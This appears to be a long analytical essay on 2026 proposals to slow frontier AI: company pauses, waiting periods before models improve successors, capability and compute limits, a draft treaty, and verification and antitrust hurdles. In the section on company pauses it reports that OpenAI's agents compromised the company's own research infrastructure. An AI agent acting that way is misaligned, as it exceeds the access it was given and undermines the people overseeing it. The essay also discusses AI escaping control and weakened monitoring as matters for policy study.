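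How far this argument counts against slowing depends on who else slows down. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models anyone can download trail the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Defenders with access to the best models therefore have about half a year to fix the weaknesses those models find before attackers can download something comparable. That head start would shrink if only the leading companies slowed, but defenders would have longer if the developers of open-weight models slowed as well. Pachocki also wrote that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness.

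### China and the size of the American lead

After the July employees' letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Leavy (2026) makes the same objection to Amodei's proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei largely accepts the objection's premise. He argues, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he fears, China could dominate them militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

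The available measurements suggest that this lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For open-weight models in cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long.

If American developers stopped entirely while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would catch up in three months, on Raschka's figure. If the Americans instead continued at half speed, their lead would last six months, but they would make only three months' worth of progress in that time, so the total delay would still be three months. Even on the cybersecurity figure, the delay would be only six or seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. To gain that much time, the United States would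 need China to slow down too, or would have to accept losing its lead for a while.

Public models are an imperfect measure of how long the United States could wait. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Benchmark scores can also hide differences in how well models do real work. And the calculation assumes that Chinese progress would continue unchanged. If Chinese developers partly rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy. But Parrack warns that China could close much or all of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

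Parrack thinks the United States can risk slowing down because its more important advantage is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. Anthropic has likewise described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and the basis of the democracies' lead. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. It could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models were equally good.

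This makes a slowdown look less risky than the three-month figure does, but only if American export controls continue to keep advanced chips from China. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American chips were divided among rival companies.

Bauschard asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. A country whose model scores higher on benchmarks still needs minerals, factories and engineers to build drones. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. Trying to stay far ahead is also dangerous, because Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before it fell too far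 behind. Salib (2026) makes a related argument in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

### Who should slow, and who should decide

President Trump said repeatedly in mid-September that slowing down was unnecessary and would endanger the American lead, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026). He wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same people who recently said climate change would. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also dissented, while the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei.

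David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposes a system of government approval and wants product liability, companies' legal responsibility for harm their products cause, to discipline AI developers. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for, but it works less well against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth or leaves nobody to sue.

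The employees who signed the letter wanted more than voluntary restraint. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, as quoted in CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Such an option is easier to defend than slowing now, because the ability to slow down could prove useful even if the worst forecasts are wrong. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that "they could just stop," since the signatories included people who run the companies.

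Axios explains the companies' reluctance to slow as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off if they slowed together, but each has an incentive to continue whatever the others do. Each company still has a responsibility to take smaller steps alone, and OpenAI's two-week training halt showed that such steps are possible. But the dilemma explains why Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns and still called for shared safety bars.

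The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the companies should stop, whether or not their rivals do. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, and argues that a driver who cannot see the edge needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he is even more critical of the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has since adopted. He calculates that it would add up to 84 days of delay over six generations of models. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

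The comparison is persuasive if developers cannot tell how close they are to losing control. If tests can warn them reliably, slowing down would give them time to stop. The decline in monitoring makes such warning less likely, which strengthens Häggström's case. Amodei answers that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. One company stopping work would indeed not stop the others, but it might make them and the public take the danger more seriously.

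In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei or any other company leader set the pace of AI development. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it did not stop Amodei from preparing to take Anthropic public. He particularly doubts Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing will either depend on the industry for their pay or earn so much less than its employees that they end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

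Amodei does want governments to require the same access at other companies, which partly answers this. But Karpf's point about incentives also applies to decisions about speed, since a company that sets its own pace can change it when slowing becomes expensive. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would have a better claim to speak for the public than a chief executive, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

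## Ways to slow development, and what has been tried

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own work, and each decided for itself when to stop and resume. Some proposals would go much further, up to an international ban on large training runs. They differ in what they limit, who would enforce the limit, and how anyone would notice a breach.

### What company pauses achieved

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran programs in isolated containers for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some reinforcement learning on Astra-class models continued, but until 6 August most of its computing went to testing new safety and security measures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*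 (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources toward safety.

OpenAI added a second restriction on 7 August, after finding preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could run the model only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class work fell a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI's September report. But allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

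A limit on a single model therefore mostly changed which models OpenAI's researchers worked on. The restriction still kept a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, as intended, and experiments on weaker models may have been less useful. The data also cover just one week and one kind of training. But a rule intended to slow a whole company would have to limit its total research computing, or govern how the company uses the computing that a restriction frees up. Outsiders know about the shift only because OpenAI published it. If the company had quietly broken its own pause, only its staff could have noticed.

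Anthropic's scaling policy once tied each level of capability to safety measures, and the company pledged not to train more powerful models until those measures were ready. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) describes. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because there are limits to what a single developer can achieve. It also lets the board and senior executives veto big advances in capability. However, Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time, so it depends on trust.

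Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

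The delay probably does little to slow capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model's figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold, so the eventual model may be better than the one they would have trained in November. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can cost a company its lead without holding back the field. The delay's main benefit may be the safety work that the reassigned staff do.

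Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic from using unreleased models for research.

### A waiting period before models improve their successors

The delay accompanied a more ambitious plan, a law for companies at or near the frontier that Amodei (2026) outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also impose what he calls a speed limit, in the form of a waiting period. For a fixed time after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models.

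AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and Amodei sees no need to ban that. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period would separate the two without requiring regulators to classify every use of AI in research.

He proposes that the law start with a period of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a period of only 14 days, as an experiment, and exempts safety and security work.

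Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days but has to wait 60 days before using each one for research. If research on the next model could not begin until the wait ended, that model would arrive 60 days later. But the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. If they did the research half as fast as the new one, the wait would delay the next model by only 30 days.

| Waiting period | Longest possible cycle | Maximum increase | Increase if older models work half as fast |
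|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% | 6% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | 25% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% | 38% |

The same wait would matter more if AI shortened the cycle. On a 60-day cycle, a 60-day wait could double the time between models. This makes a fixed wait useful in a rule against runaway progress, because it slows development substantially only when development is fast.

Lifland, who has modeled the effects in more detail, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer waits assume that the rule starts in January 2027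 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades.

Anthropic enforces its own wait, whereas under the proposed law an agency would enforce it. Evaluators inside the company could check records of which model did which work. They would find the safety exemption harder to apply, because a project that makes training more reliable can improve both safety and capabilities.

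Häggström now thinks his comparison with a car in fog was too kind to Amodei, whose plan would slow the car only to 85 km/h. Even his estimate of 84 days' total delay assumes no progress during the waits. He objects most to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "Race to the Top" by setting an example, so that competitors copy its safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate and that its example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He also complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that the right choices can make the risks very small. If competitors adopt the 14-day wait,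 that will be some evidence for Amodei's strategy, but they will be copying a wait that he considers too short to put into law.

### Limits tied to capability

A waiting period applies no matter how safe the new model is. The alternative is to let companies advance only when they can show that their safeguards are good enough. Amodei's last principle would do this by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

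Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, according to Landymore. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

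Downes is right that the proposal does not yet rule anything out. A limit that rises with the evidence could still hold a company back if someone else judges the evidence. Pachocki's call for mandatory safety bars therefore goes further than voluntary restraint. A company that meets such a bar quickly need not slow down, but one that cannot meet it has to stop. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly, which would help regulators see when a company was approaching a bar.

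Regulators would then have to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. Lifland thinks risk assessment is too immature for them to avoid contested judgments. He still wants governments to be able to block training, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests, but he would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would also deal with the substitution that OpenAI observed, because moving chips from one model to another would not increase the total a company was allowed to use.

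Altman's proposal also needs a way to measure intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next one. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities a model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

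A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one in two, its perplexity would fall to 2.

OpenAI published the logarithm of this score for 13 of its models, tested on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The measure is useful for pacing development because it can show when the rate of progress changes.

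It is less suitable for limiting superintelligence relative to people, because it compares models with one another, and someone would have to work out what a given score means for a model's ability to outwit a person. OpenAI also measured its models before reinforcement learning, so the published scores would not reflect the effects of the kind of training it paused in July. Other developers would also need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

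Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Such efficiency gains would also weaken Lifland's cap, because models could keep improving under it as researchers learned to do more with the same chips.

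### A pause by agreement, or a treaty

In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to pause that companies could use together. Several well-resourced developers in different countries would agree in advance on what would trigger and end a pause, and each would be able to verify that the others had stopped. The company argued that one developer could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change who was ahead (quoted in *What's Happening Now*). Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported that the company planned to discuss the details with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

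The main critics of this idea disagree about whether there is a danger. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that RSI in software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the danger is already too great for an option to slow down to be enough. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence and set up an international agency to enforce the ban.

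The draft limits both training and chips:

- **Training:** Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, far less than companies already use for frontier models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the agency's approval, and smaller ones would be free. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³.
- **Chips:** Within 120 days, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that the agency could monitor and inspect. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

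The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. At their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size would need two years to reach the main training limit, which would give inspectors a good chance of finding it. But the same cluster could reach the limit for further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. The draft is therefore better at preventing someone from secretly training a new model than from secretly improving an existing one, especially if someone has already stolen or copied its weights.

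Governments would enforce the ban at home. The agency could look for violations with inspections and records of chip transfers, and countries could use satellites and other intelligence. A majority of the agency's 15-member council could order an inspection of a suspected site. The drafters call their numerical limits best guesses, and the agency could change them. It could also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the limits.

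### Verification, antitrust law and the White House accord

Each form of slowing needs different evidence of compliance. Large training runs need large data centers, which are hard to hide. Scientific American presents this infrastructure as a complication for enforcement, which is true if inspectors have to know what every chip is doing, but finding the chips is easier. A waiting period is harder to verify from outside, because a company that broke it would use the same data centers as one that kept it. Only records of how staff used the new model would show the difference.

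Evaluators inside the companies could examine those records, but Anthropic was able to remove evidence from METR's published assessment. A rival company or a foreign government that relied on such checks would want the evaluators to report breaches without the company's permission. Checks between countries are even less developed. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but each government chooses what to report.

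Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle to coordinated slowing. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

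Altman's position is reasonable for steps that a company takes alone, such as OpenAI's July pause or Anthropic's 14-day wait. But Altman's November proposal and Anthropic's June proposal would both require companies to negotiate limits with each other, which carries more legal risk. A law that set the same rule for everyone would largely avoid this risk, because companies would be following the law instead of making agreements among themselves. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its November report, *AI & Antitrust*, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could at least clarify which safety discussions are lawful.

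The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. He doesn't mention any limit on pace in the accord, and two months later he was still proposing the waiting period and the power to block training as new law. Evaluators could help enforce such limits, but their presence alone does not require a company to slow down.
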